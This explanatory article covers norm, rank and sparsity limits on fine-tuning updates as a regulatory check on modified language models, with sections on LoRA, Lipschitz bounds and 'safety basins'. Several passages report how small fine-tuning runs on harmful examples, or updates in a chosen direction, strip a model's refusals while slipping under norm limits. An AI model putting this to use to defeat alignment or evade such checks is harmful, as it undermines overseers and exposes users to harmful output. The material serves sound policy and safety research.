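# Limits on the size, rank and sparsity of fine-tuning updates

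## What are the three limits, and how do they differ?

Fine-tuning is further training of an AI model that already works, usually on a small set of examples for a particular job. A law firm, for example, might fine-tune a general language model on contracts. This training changes the numbers inside the model, and a regulator, platform or customer who has approved the original may want to limit those changes. A norm bound limits the overall size of the change, a rank bound limits the number of independent directions in which it acts, and a sparsity bound limits how many of the numbers can change.

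Shang and Chen (April 2026) present the three limits together as classes of permitted change that a policy could choose among. Researchers had already developed all three as training techniques, mostly to save memory or to stop a model from losing what it had learned. The limits are easy to state exactly because they apply only to the changes to the model's weights, not to the training data, the purpose of the fine-tuning or the model's answers.

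### Weights, fine-tuning and the update

A language model is a neural network that turns text into lists of numbers, called vectors, and passes them through a series of layers. The main operation in a layer is multiplication by a weight matrix, a rectangular grid of numbers. A matrix with 4096 rows and 4096 columns takes in a vector of 4096 numbers and returns another of the same length. Each output number is a weighted sum of all the inputs, with the weights taken from one row of the matrix. The *Glossary* of the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) defines model weights as the numerical parameters that help determine a model's output, and lists the weights of pre-trained and fine-tuned models as different types.

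A model has many such matrices. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, count six in each layer of a transformer, the standard design for language models. Four are in attention, the part that relates words to each other, and two are in the part that follows it. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, measured 168 in a Qwen model with half a billion weights.

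Training sets the weights. It starts from random values and nudges them, over and over, in whatever direction reduces the model's error on the training examples. Fine-tuning runs the same procedure on new examples but starts from the weights of the existing model. Write W0 for a weight matrix before fine-tuning and W* for the same matrix afterwards. The update is the difference, entry by entry:

Δ = W* − W0

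If a weight was 0.0213 before and is 0.0214 now, the update has 0.0001 in that place. Where the weight stayed the same, the update has a zero. Some papers call Δ the drift. For an input x, the fine-tuned matrix returns W0x + Δx, which is the old output plus a correction, and a limit on Δ is a limit on the corrections that the matrix can make. (In the deeper layers x itself will have changed too, because the layers before it have updates of their own.)

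The base model is the approved model before fine-tuning, with weights W0. In machine-learning papers, the term often refers only to a model that has had no instruction training, but an approved model may well have had a lot of it. A block is a part of the model that a rule applies to as a unit, usually a single weight matrix. An update policy defines which updates are permitted in each block, and it may set different limits for different blocks or several limits for the same block.

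### Who would limit updates, and why

An evaluation or approval applies to the weights tested. Fine-tuning changes those weights, so the old results may no longer hold. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) surveys evidence that fine-tuning on a few adversarial examples, or even on benign data, can degrade a model's safety behaviour. It includes a case in which researchers stripped the protections from a closed model through its developer's own fine-tuning service, so the concern also applies to models whose weights are not public.

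Whoever approved the model could test every modified version from scratch, which takes a lot of work when there are thousands of them, or forbid modification, which loses much of the model's value. Limiting updates is a compromise, made in the hope that a model close enough to the approved one, by some stated measure, can keep its approval or get by with a lighter check.

The parties who might want this differ in their access to the training and the weights. A provider that sells fine-tuning on its own servers runs the training and can build the limit into it. A platform that hosts other people's modified models receives the finished weights and can subtract the original weights to find the update. An auditor or regulator may have neither set of weights, since developers often keep them secret. Shang and Chen designed cryptographic proofs that an update complies for this situation.

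### Singular values

The norm bound and the rank bound both rely on the singular values of a matrix. A matrix generally stretches some inputs more than others. For example, the 2 × 2 matrix with 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere triples the length of an input along the first axis and preserves the length of an input along the second. It stretches any other input by a factor between 1 and 3. The factors 3 and 1 are the singular values of this matrix.

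Every matrix has a description like this, although the axes rarely line up with the coordinates. The matrix takes a set of input directions at right angles to one another and turns each into an output direction, with its own stretch factor. It turns the sphere of inputs of length one into an ellipsoid, and the singular values are the lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes. A 4096 × 4096 matrix has 4096 singular values, which are listed by convention in descending order, σ1 ≥ σ2 ≥ … ≥ σ4096 ≥ 0. If a singular value is zero, the matrix maps every input along the corresponding direction to zero.

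### The norm bound

A norm bound puts a ceiling ε on the size of Δ. "Size" has several reasonable meanings, and the rule has to name one. The spectral norm is the largest singular value:

‖Δ‖₂ = σ1 ≤ ε

No input of length one can produce a correction longer than this. The Frobenius norm comes from squaring every entry of the update, adding up the squares and taking the square root, which always gives the same number as doing that with the singular values:

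‖Δ‖F = √(sum of all Δij²) = √(σ1² + σ2² + …) ≤ ε

For the small matrix above, the spectral norm is 3 and the Frobenius norm is √10, about 3.16. For a random input of length one, with every direction equally likely, the average squared length of the correction is ‖Δ‖F² divided by the number of columns. So the spectral norm gives the worst case and the Frobenius norm a kind of average, though the inputs a layer receives in practice are not spread evenly across all directions.

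Neither number means much without the scale of the original weights. *Reuse or Relearn?* (2026), a study of models for Earth-observation data, therefore uses the relative change ‖Δ‖F / ‖W0‖F. For example, a 4096 × 4096 matrix whose weights have a typical size of 0.02 has a Frobenius norm of about 82, so an update of norm 0.41 changes it by half a percent.

A norm bound corresponds to regularised training, which discourages the weights from moving far from where they started. Developers usually do this by adding a penalty to the training loss that grows with the distance. In *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning*, Gouk, Hospedales and Pontil (2020) instead set a hard cap on how far each layer could move from its original weights. After each training step, they shrank any layer's update that exceeded the cap back to the permitted size. This guarantees the bound. A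 penalty does not, because a large enough gain on the training examples can outweigh it, so a developer who used one would still have to measure the final update before claiming to comply.

### The rank bound

The rank of an update is the number of its singular values that are not zero, and a rank bound requires

rank(Δ) ≤ r

In a matrix of rank one, every row is a multiple of the same row. The correction it makes depends only on how far the input points in one particular direction, and it always lies along a single output direction. A rank-8 matrix has eight input directions and eight output directions. *Norm-Bounded Low-Rank Adaptation* (Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester, 2025) treats rank and norm as two different notions of a matrix's size, with rank describing the dimensionality of its operation and norm describing the magnitude.

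Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the corresponding training practice. Hu and colleagues freeze W0 and train two thin matrices, B with r columns and A with r rows, whose product is the update:

W* = W0 + BA

BA can never have a rank above r. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged base model. Hu and colleagues hypothesised that the changes needed to adapt a model have a low "intrinsic rank", and in their experiments with GPT-3 a rank of one or two could be enough in matrices whose full rank was 12,288. They limited the rank to reduce costs, and training rank-four updates to two of the attention matrices in each layer cut the file for each adapted version of GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

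After training, a developer can add BA to W0, and the result looks like any other weight matrix. The low rank of BA shows only when someone subtracts the base weights.

### The sparsity bound

A sparsity bound limits the number of weights that differ from the base model:

number of entries with Δij ≠ 0 ≤ k

The sparsity limit does not restrict how far those k weights move. It is based on selective tuning, in which the developer picks some weights to train and freezes the rest. *Gradient-based Parameter Selection for Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2023) uses a mask, a grid of ones and zeros with the same shape as the weight matrix, which cancels the training signal wherever it has a zero. *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning with Diff Pruning* (2020) describes an earlier version, which learns a vector of differences from the fixed pretrained weights and penalizes the number of nonzero differences.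 Hu and colleagues compared LoRA with two cruder selections, training only a model's last two layers and training only its biases, the constants that a layer adds after multiplying.

Selective tuning fits Shang and Chen's sparse class better than prefix tuning, the practice they match to it. Prefix tuning trains additional vectors that are inserted alongside the user's text, and Hu and colleagues group it with methods that optimise a layer's inputs. It leaves the existing weights unchanged, so Δ is zero under the definition above.

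### Four updates of the same size

Four updates to a 4096 × 4096 matrix, which has 16,777,216 weights, can all have the same Frobenius norm, 0.4096. The uniform update adds 0.0001 to every weight, and the random-sign update adds or subtracts 0.0001 at every weight according to a coin toss, so both have norm 4096 × 0.0001. The diagonal update adds 0.0064 to each of the 4096 weights on the diagonal, so its norm is √4096 × 0.0064, or 64 × 0.0064. The single-entry update adds 0.4096 to one weight.

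| Update | Frobenius norm | Spectral norm | Rank | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform: 0.0001 added to every entry | 0.41 | 0.41 | 1 | all 16,777,216 |
| Single-entry: 0.41 added to one entry | 0.41 | 0.41 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagonal: 0.0064 added to each diagonal entry | 0.41 | 0.0064 | 4096 | 4096 |
| Random-sign: +0.0001 or −0.0001 at every entry | 0.41 | about 0.013 | 4096 | all 16,777,216 |

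The uniform update has identical rows, so its rank is one. When the input's 4096 numbers are all equal, the update's tiny changes add up to a correction 0.41 times as long as the input, but when the numbers sum to zero, the correction is zero. The single-entry update takes one coordinate of the input and adds 0.41 times its value to one coordinate of the output. The diagonal update adds 0.0064 times the input to the output, so its effect is equally weak in all 4096 dimensions.

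In the random-sign update, the small changes mostly cancel. According to a standard result in *Non-asymptotic theory of random matrices* (2010), the largest singular value of a large N × n matrix of independent random entries with mean zero and variance one is about √N + √n. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix this is 64 + 64 = 128, so with entries of size 0.0001 the spectral norm is about 0.0128. At this size, the matrix almost certainly has full rank, 4096. The uniform and random-sign updates change every weight by the same amount and differ only in the signs, but the uniform update has a spectral norm about 32 times larger and a rank of 1.

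A Frobenius bound of 0.5 permits all four updates to this matrix and a bound of 0.4 permits none, so no Frobenius bound can distinguish them. A spectral bound of 0.05 permits the diagonal and random-sign updates. A rank bound of 8 permits only the single-entry and uniform updates, and a sparsity bound of 5000 permits the single-entry and diagonal updates. The choice of norm also matters a good deal. Gouk and colleagues preferred a norm that takes the largest sum of absolute changes in any row. By that measure the random-sign and uniform updates are both 0.41, whereas the spectral norm of the random-sign update is 32 times smaller than that of the uniform update.

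Real updates are less regular than these examples. When Altaf fine-tuned all the weights of two small models, the updates were technically full rank, but they had a few strong directions and many weak ones. The stable rank, ‖Δ‖F² / ‖Δ‖₂², summarizes this shape. It is 1 for the uniform and single-entry updates, 4096 for the diagonal update and 1024 for the random-sign update, which is a quarter of the width, as Altaf's formula gives for any square random matrix. For an instruction-tuned Qwen model, the average stable rank Altaf found was about 10% of the maximum, compared with 44% for random matrices of the same shapes, many of which are not square. Ordinary full fine-tuning would therefore far exceed a rank bound of 8, even though its strongest directions are well above the noise level.

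### How the measures constrain one another

Two relations hold for every update. The norms satisfy

‖Δ‖₂ ≤ ‖Δ‖F ≤ √rank(Δ) × ‖Δ‖₂

A Frobenius bound of ε on an update Δ also guarantees a spectral bound of ε, because ‖Δ‖F² is the sum of the squared singular values and so is at least as large as the biggest of them, σ1². The reverse guarantee is much looser. The sum has as many nonzero terms as the rank of Δ, and none is larger than σ1², so a spectral bound of ε on a 4096 × 4096 matrix allows a Frobenius norm of up to 64ε. Adding a rank bound of 8 would lower that maximum to about 2.8ε.

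The rank of an update also cannot exceed the number of weights it changes. An update that changes k weights is a sum of k single-weight updates, each of rank one, and the rank of a sum is never more than the sum of the ranks. So a sparsity bound of 8 implies a rank bound of 8. But a sparsity bound stops limiting rank once it allows even a small fraction of the weights to change. The diagonal update has full rank and changes only one weight in every 4096, about 0.02% of the matrix.

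Apart from these relations, meeting one limit does little to ensure that an update meets the others. Multiplying the uniform update by a thousand, so that it adds 0.1 to every weight, raises both norms to about 410 but leaves the rank at one. The single-entry update can grow in the same way while still changing only one weight. Neither a rank bound nor a sparsity bound limits size, and standard LoRA doesn't limit it either. Wang and colleagues devised their version of LoRA to enforce both a rank bound and a norm bound. Conversely, adding random noise of ±0.000000001 to every entry of the single-entry update changes the norms by a few millionths at most, but it raises the rank from 1 to about 4096 and the number of changed weights from 1 to nearly 17 million.

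### How many numbers remain free

The limits also differ in how many numbers can be chosen independently. Without any limit, a developer can set all 16.8 million entries of the update. LoRA replaces them with r(d_in + d_out) trainable numbers, in the notation of *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026), where r is the rank and d_in and d_out are the input and output widths of the matrix. At rank 8, that is 8 × 8192 = 65,536 numbers. Of these, 64 are redundant, because multiplying the thin matrix B by any invertible 8 × 8 matrix and the thin matrix A by its inverse leaves the update BA unchanged. A rank-8 update therefore has 65,472 free numbers, or 0.39% of the full matrix.

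A sparsity bound of k = 65,472 leaves the same number of free values, but the developer also chooses their positions. A 4096 × 4096 matrix has 2²⁴ positions, so each choice of position can carry up to 24 bits of information in addition to the value itself. A policy could remove that choice by specifying the permitted positions in advance.

A norm bound limits only the combined size of the update's 16.8 million entries. A Frobenius bound of 0.41 allows every weight to move up or down by 0.0001, in any pattern. There are 2^16,777,216 such patterns, including the uniform and random-sign updates.

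## What does a limit on the size of an update allow?

An update within a norm bound can change every weight, at full rank and in any direction. The bound limits how much the update can change each layer's output for a given input. This guarantee is firm for a single layer but weakens quickly over multiple layers, and for a transformer the resulting limit is usually too large to be useful. The practical effect of a norm bound is therefore mostly an experimental question, and experiments show that the direction of a change matters far more than its size.

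### The guarantee for one layer

For an input x, a spectral bound of ε limits the correction that the update makes to the layer's output:

‖Δx‖ ≤ ε‖x‖

An input of 4096 numbers with a typical size of 1 has length 64, so a limit of 0.05 lets the output move by at most 3.2. This bound holds for every such input, including untested ones, and for every update within the limit, including one that an attacker designed. It does not cover how later layers transform the movement.

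A Frobenius bound of ε gives the same guarantee, but the two differ in what else they rule out.

### Spectral or Frobenius?

A spectral bound applies to each direction separately, so a bound of ε still permits a Frobenius norm of up to 64ε in a 4096-wide matrix. A Frobenius bound limits the total change across all directions, so a larger change in one leaves less room for change in the others.

A Frobenius bound of 0.41 allows the weights of a 4096 by 4096 matrix to change by up to 0.0001 on average. A spectral bound of 0.41 allows an average change of up to 0.0064, which gives the update a Frobenius norm of about 26. If the typical weight is 0.02, the update's norm is then almost a third of the norm of the original matrix. A spectral bound therefore allows a large total change when the change is spread over many directions.

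The Frobenius bound is lenient in the opposite case, when an update is concentrated in one direction. Ordinary updates are fairly spread out. Altaf found a stable rank of about 10% of the maximum in the Qwen model, and a 4096-wide update with that stable rank would have a Frobenius norm about 20 times its spectral norm. Any Frobenius limit that allows this update also allows one that acts in a single direction with a spectral norm about 20 times as large. A spectral limit set at the ordinary update's spectral norm would forbid the concentrated update, but it would allow a Frobenius norm about three times the ordinary one.

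A policymaker who worries about a strong reaction to a narrow set of inputs should prefer the spectral norm, and one who worries about the total amount of change should prefer the Frobenius norm. A policy can use both, but it needs to specify which norm each limit uses, because the Frobenius norm of a 4096-wide matrix can be up to 64 times its spectral norm. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (Shang and Chen, 2026) defines the norm-bounded class with the spectral norm, but its example policy for a transformer puts Frobenius limits on the feedforward layers, and the random-projection check it proposes responds to the Frobenius norm.

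### From one layer to many

When every layer has an update, the second layer receives an input that the first has already shifted. It stretches the shift and adds a correction of its own, and the third layer does the same to the result. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, proved a limit on the total. They wanted it in order to explain why trained networks do well on examples they have not seen, but it applies to any change in the weights. For a network with d layers, weights W1 to Wd and updates Δ1 to Δd, the output moves by at most

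e × B × (‖W1‖₂ × … × ‖Wd‖₂) × (‖Δ1‖₂/‖W1‖₂ + … + ‖Δd‖₂/‖Wd‖₂)

Here e is the constant 2.718… and B is the maximum length of an input. The output can be no longer than the product of B and the layers' norms, and it reaches that length only if every layer stretches its input as much as it can. The last bracket is the sum of the relative changes.

The result has three conditions. The network must be a plain chain of matrix multiplications separated by ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero. Input vectors must have length at most B. The spectral norm of each update must be at most 1/d of the norm of its layer. ReLUs help because they never move two vectors further apart, so only the matrices can amplify a shift.

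Suppose a network has 32 layers, each with spectral norm 2, and fine-tuning changes each layer by 0.1%, an update of spectral norm 0.002. This is well within the condition, which allows a change of up to 1/32, or about 3%, per layer. The relative changes add up to 0.032, and multiplying by e gives 0.087, so the output can move by at most about 9% of the largest possible output.

The 9% is measured against the largest possible output, which is 2³² times the length of the input, or about 4.3 billion times. An output could be that long only if every layer received a vector pointing exactly along its direction of greatest stretch. If a real output is about as long as the input, the bound allows a change some 370 million times the length of the output itself. The bound is this loose because it multiplies 32 norms together. Avoiding the factor e by adding up the terms directly still gives about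 3.3% for updates this small. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) includes the square of the same product in its own bound, as an indicator of how sensitive the network's output is to its input.

Neyshabur and colleagues point out that the product no longer grows extremely large when the spectral norms are close to one. For 32 layers of norm 1, the same 0.1% changes would move the output by at most 9% of the length of the input, which is a usable limit. However, developers do not normally train language models to have this property.

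### Attention and normalisation

Transformers do not meet the conditions in any case. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if moving the input by some distance never moves the output by more than L times that distance. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) note in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* that self-attention is not globally Lipschitz. No single L works for all inputs because attention compares words by multiplying vectors computed from the input with one another, so its scores grow with the square of the input's size.

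Layer normalisation rescales each vector to a standard size. This caps the size of the vectors that attention receives, which makes a finite bound possible. But it also divides by the spread of the vector's entries, which magnifies small differences when the spread is tiny. Implementations keep the divisor away from zero by adding a small constant to its square. With the common value of 0.00001, one normalisation step can still magnify a difference about 316 times.

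Newhouse and colleagues tried to build transformers with a proven bound. They removed the normalisation, modified the attention, and limited the norm of every weight matrix throughout training. At 145 million weights, a model with L below 10 predicted 21.2% of tokens correctly on internet text, against 39.4% for an ordinary model. They could match the ordinary model only by letting the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴. That model's largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, so the bound, though correct, was useless as a description of what the model does.

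These figures are for changes to the input, but the same problem applies to changes to the weights. An update to an early layer affects the output through all the later layers, so the size of its effect depends on how strongly those layers respond to changes in their inputs.

Shang and Chen claim, in one version of their paper, that a norm bound of ε on the update limits the change in output to Lε. This holds only if L measures sensitivity to the weights. The usual Lipschitz constant measures sensitivity to the inputs, so it doesn't guarantee this limit. For example, a layer whose base weights are all zero has a Lipschitz constant of 0 for inputs, but an update can still change its output by ε‖x‖. With the right L, the claim is true more or less by definition, and the usefulness of the bound depends on the value of L. Shang and Chen concede that the bound can be conservative, and for a transformer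 it seems to be extremely conservative. If L were 10²⁶⁴, guaranteeing that the output changes by no more than 1 would require an ε of at most 10⁻²⁶⁴, while the smallest positive number that the standard 32-bit format can hold is about 10⁻⁴⁵. Tighter estimates of L exist, but computing its exact value is hard even for simpler networks.

### What random changes do to safety

Since theory gives so little guidance, researchers have tested the effect of moving the weights of real models. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) added random noise to four chat models of 7 or 8 billion weights, scaling it to the Frobenius norm of each layer. At each distance they gave the model 80 harmful requests and counted refusals. The models stayed as safe as before within a region near the original weights, which the paper calls a "safety basin". Further out, safety collapsed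 almost in a single step, and by the time the noise exceeded half of the layers' norm, the models had broken down completely.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found similar basins for other abilities. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 on every weight of Qwen2.5-7B left its safety score at the maximum, and its scores in mathematics and general knowledge were steady up to 0.0015. Its coding score fell from 0.88 to 0.74 at 0.0035 and to zero at 0.006. For a 4096-wide matrix with a typical weight of 0.02, noise of 0.001 has a Frobenius norm of 4.1, which is 5% of the matrix's own norm. The basins were wider in larger models, and a model with half a billion weights hardly had one.

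More recent results are less reassuring. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) added three levels of random noise to the weights of two models. They also quantised the weights, storing them at a lower precision of 4 bits each. Quantisation is an update that changes nearly every weight slightly, generally at full rank, so a norm bound is the only one of the three limits that could sensibly permit it. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model answered, according to the classifier supplied with the HarmBench test set, and the perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

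| Change to the weights | Llama-3-8B: perplexity | Llama-3-8B: harmful answers | Qwen2-7B: perplexity | Qwen2-7B: harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 10.7% | 7.6 | 29.7% |
| 4-bit weights | 9.0 | 21.0% | 8.0 | 27.7% |
| Noise, lowest level | 10.4 | 14.7% | 10.0 | 31.4% |
| Noise, middle level | 13.9 | 15.7% | 13.9 | 30.2% |
| Noise, highest level | 20.8 | 16.7% | 22.1 | 24.9% |

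In the Llama model, harmful answers rose at every level of noise. Quantisation doubled them but barely affected perplexity. It harmed safety more than the heaviest noise did, and general ability much less. This hints that the form of a change matters as well as its size, although Liu and colleagues did not match the noise and quantisation for size. In the Qwen model, quantisation made little difference.

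The measured effect of noise on Qwen's safety depends on the classifier used. The highest level of noise reduced harmful answers according to the HarmBench classifier, but raised them from 30.7% to 39.0% according to Llama Guard 3. Measures disagreed even more in a harsher test that used 4-bit activations as well as 4-bit weights. This pushed Qwen's perplexity above 3,000, so its output was almost entirely gibberish. The HarmBench classifier found no harmful answers, while a check for refusal phrases counted every answer as harmful because none began with a refusal. Peng and colleagues also relied on a check for refusal phrases, though they report that their models still wrote fluently after safety had collapsed.

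The basin and the gradual slope differ less than they seem to. Peng and colleagues surveyed distances up to half of the layers' norm with 80 prompts, so a rise of four percentage points is about three prompts. Whether a regulator could call the neighbourhood of Llama-3-8B a basin depends on whether they tolerate a few extra harmful answers.

### Small changes in a chosen direction

All of this concerns random changes. *AsFT*, a 2025 paper on safer fine-tuning, formally defines the safety basin by how far a model can move along two random directions while its rate of harmful answers stays below a threshold. The definition does not cover an update of the same size in some other direction, and training does not pick its directions at random.

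Chen and colleagues compared directions at equal size. They took the update from each of several fine-tuning runs on Qwen2.5-7B, rescaled it to the same norm as the random noise, and measured how the model's scores changed along it. They also searched by optimisation for the most damaging direction of that norm. The results fell into a clear order:

- Along random directions, scores stayed flat and then dropped.
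- The update that turned the model into its official long-context version behaved much like a random one and preserved safety over a similar distance.
- Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, gave a narrower and steeper basin.
- After ten steps of training on harmful examples, safety collapsed quickly along the direction of the update, while the other abilities stayed intact.
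- Along the most damaging direction, every ability was gone at the smallest distance they tried.

The harmful-examples case should worry a regulator most. The model loses only its refusals and otherwise works as well as before, so the change is harder to notice than a loss of all its abilities.

High-dimensional geometry explains most of the gap. A small update changes any smooth score roughly in proportion to the update's component along the score's steepest direction. A random update in n dimensions typically has only about 1/√n of its length along any given direction. For a model with 7 billion weights, √n is about 84,000, so an update along the steepest direction changes the score roughly 84,000 times as much as a typical random update of the same norm. Training approximately follows the steepest direction on its own examples, which is why a few examples can have a large effect.

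Peng and colleagues showed how few. They fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-2-7B-chat on 10 harmful examples, and the share of 520 harmful requests that it answered went from 0.2% to 85.2%. With 100 examples it reached 95.4%. When they mixed 100 safe examples in with the 100 harmful ones, the share stayed at 0.2%, even though this run trained for ten passes over the data instead of five and so processed four times as many examples. More training did less damage because it pulled in a different direction. (One would want the norms of the two updates to be sure that the safe model had moved at least as far.)

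There is a way to get a guarantee that covers every direction, and its size is instructive. Chen and colleagues consider a model that adds fresh random noise to its weights before it is used. Its average score blends the scores of many neighbouring models, and a small shift of the centre changes the blend only a little. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the average safety score before fine-tuning is p, then afterwards it is at least

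Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖Δ‖/σ)

where ‖Δ‖ is the Frobenius norm of the update to the whole model and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. This holds for any fine-tuning at all, malicious or not. For Qwen2.5-7B they established an average safety score of at least 0.9 with σ = 0.003. An update of norm 0.003 then leaves a guaranteed score of 0.61, and at 0.0038 the guarantee is down to 0.5. The noise itself, spread over 7 billion weights, has a norm of about 250. So the model tolerates a random change some 65,000 times larger than the largest change for which the formula promises even a coin toss.

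Real updates are well outside that range. In one version of their paper, Shang and Chen report that the layers of a fine-tuned GPT-2, a much smaller model, moved by 0.3 to 2.9 under a limit of 3.0. Even at a norm of 0.3, the formula gives no guarantee. Chen and colleagues propose enlarging the basins during the original training, and they expect bigger models to need smaller movements, but the gap is a factor of a hundred or more. For now, a norm bound that permits ordinary fine-tuning also permits an update that removes a model's refusals.

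### Absolute and relative limits

In GPT-2, the layer that moved most moved about ten times as far as the layer that moved least, so a single limit of 3.0 was tight for the first and very loose for the second. This limit does not carry over to other models either. Shang and Chen use a limit of 0.05 in the other version of the paper.

An absolute ε is stricter in some layers than in others for at least two reasons. One is the scale of the base weights. Multiplying one layer's weights in a ReLU network by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves the network's function unchanged, but it makes a fixed ε ten times stricter for the first layer, relative to its weights, and ten times looser for the second. The other reason is the shape of the matrix. The first feedforward matrix in a transformer layer might take in 4096 numbers and return 16,384. A spectral limit of 0.1 on its update lets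 a typical output entry move by up to 0.05 times the size of a typical input entry. For the next matrix, which goes from 16,384 back to 4096, the same limit allows 0.2 times. Newhouse and colleagues correct for shape by measuring the spectral norm in units of √(output width / input width).

A relative bound, such as ‖Δ‖ ≤ 0.01 × ‖W0‖, removes the dependence on scale. It also fits the theory better, because the limit that Neyshabur and colleagues proved depends on the relative change in each layer. In a ReLU network of d layers, capping every layer's relative spectral change at δ would limit the change in the output to e × d × δ times the largest possible output.

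The choice of norm matters even more here than for absolute limits. In a 4096-wide matrix with a typical weight of 0.02, the uniform update of 0.0001 per weight is a 0.5% change in the Frobenius norm. If the base weights were random, their spectral norm would be about 2.56, and the same update would change it by up to 16%. (A trained matrix usually has a larger top singular value, which would lower this percentage.) The diagonal update with the same Frobenius norm would change the spectral norm by at most 0.25%. A 0.5% change in the Frobenius norm could therefore be either a slight change in the response to every input or a fairly strong new response to one pattern in the input.

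Relative bounds also fail where the base weights are zero or close to it. A bias that starts at zero could not change at all, so a policy would need a small absolute allowance for such blocks. Both kinds of limit still require measuring what legitimate fine-tuning does to each block, which is how Shang and Chen suggest setting ε. Some legitimate changes are very large by any norm. For example, reordering the neurons in a layer, along with the weights applied to their outputs, can change nearly every weight in the block without changing the model's behaviour.

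## What does a limit on the rank of an update allow?

A limit on rank prevents an update from adding large amounts of new information or replacing a matrix with an unrelated one. Even a rank-one limit allows most changes that draw on what the model can already do. Rank-one updates have taught reasoning models to refuse harmful requests, and a rank-one update has also made a model broadly malicious.

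### How LoRA keeps to the bound

LoRA limits the rank of its update by making it the product BA of two thin matrices, which most implementations also multiply by a scaling factor γ. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix at rank 8, A reduces the input's 4096 numbers to 8. Each of B's 8 columns is then multiplied by one of these numbers, and the results are added together. Whatever values training gives A and B, the update can only add a mixture of those 8 columns to the layer's output, so developers don't need a penalty or cap to stay within the limit.

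Conversely, any matrix of rank 8 or less equals some product of this kind, so a rank bound of 8 permits exactly the updates that LoRA could in principle produce at that rank. The developer can also meet the bound without LoRA, by fine-tuning all the weights and then keeping only the components of the update with the eight largest singular values. No other rank-8 matrix is closer to the full update in either the spectral or the Frobenius norm.

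### Rank one in every matrix

The bound applies to each matrix separately, and a large model has hundreds of them. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study from the AI company Thinking Machines, counts about 3 million trainable numbers in a rank-one adapter for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion weights. A rank-one update to a matrix needs one number for each input and one for each output. In each of the model's 32 layers, the input and output widths of the seven matrices add up to 81,920. That makes 2.6 million numbers, and the matrix that produces the final word scores adds 0.13 million.

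A policy meant to limit changes to the model as a whole would have to cap the sum of the ranks or name the matrices that may change. The choice of matrices matters a good deal. Thinking Machines found that rank-256 adapters on the attention matrices learned less than rank-128 adapters on the feedforward matrices, although both had about 250 million trainable values. Adding the attention adapters to the feedforward adapters gave no further benefit. A regulator might therefore restrict learning more by freezing the feedforward layers than by halving the permitted rank.

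### Size remains free

A rank-one update responds to only one input direction, but its output can still be much larger than the base matrix's output for nearly every input. A random input of 4096 numbers typically has about 1/64 of its length along any given direction, so an update whose one singular value is 1,000 adds a correction about 16 times as long as the input.

In ordinary LoRA training, the size of the update depends on settings such as γ and the learning rate, which controls the length of each training step. These settings can matter as much as the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) compares models that did almost equally well on the task they were trained on. The LoRA models usually forgot less of what the base model could do, but under some settings they forgot more than the fully fine-tuned models. So a policy that fixes the rank and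 leaves these settings to the developer does not control forgetting.

### What low-rank updates can express

Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, asked what rank a developer would need to turn one network into another. They began with a chain of L square matrices with nothing between them, which acts as a single matrix, their product. Let E be the difference between the target matrix and this product. If each matrix in the chain receives the best possible update of rank R, the spectral norm of the remaining error is

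σ_(RL+1)(E)

which is the singular value of E in position RL + 1. The ranks add up along the chain, so rank-8 updates to 32 matrices can do as much as a single rank-256 update to their product. Once RL reaches the rank of E, the match is exact.

For networks with ReLUs, Zeng and Lee proved that a frozen network can become an exact copy of any shallower network of the same width if

R ≥ width × (depth of target / depth of frozen network)

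The formula is exact when the frozen depth is a multiple of the target's. With 32 layers of width 4096, rank 512 is enough to copy any network of four layers, even if the frozen weights are random. The weight matrices must be non-singular, meaning that they map no direction to zero. Certain matrices formed by adding low-rank corrections to their products must also be non-singular. Random matrices almost surely meet this condition. The inputs must be bounded, and the biases must be free to change. The proof uses large biases to keep every ReLU switched on, so that a group of layers behaves like one matrix.

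A policy that limits only the rank of an update leaves the biases unrestricted. A bias is a single column of numbers, so any change to it has rank at most one and satisfies every rank bound. The policy also has to freeze the biases or limit them in some other way.

Zeng and Lee's result for transformers requires updates with a rank of about half the model's width, or 2048 in a model of width 4096, to reach any target model of the same size. Most of the updates go to the attention matrices. Zeng and Lee left out skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and standard language models all have them. The theorems prove only that suitable updates exist, and training may not find them.

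These results are somewhat reassuring about very low ranks. Rank-512 updates to 32 layers contain about 134 million numbers, twice the number of weights in the four-layer target. Rank-8 updates contain only 2.1 million, far too few to reproduce every such target. But the required rank falls when the frozen model is close to the target, and a capable language model is already close to many behaviours that a regulator would want to prevent. The ranks proven sufficient can also be higher than necessary. In small experiments with ReLU networks of width 16, ordinary training at low ranks came closer to the target than the updates constructed in the proof.

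### How much learning fits

Early evidence suggested that low ranks would seriously restrict fine-tuning. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-2-7B on Python code and counted the directions needed to account for 90% of an update's squared Frobenius norm. After 250 million tokens, the count was 10 to 100 times the ranks typically used in LoRA, and it grew with further training.

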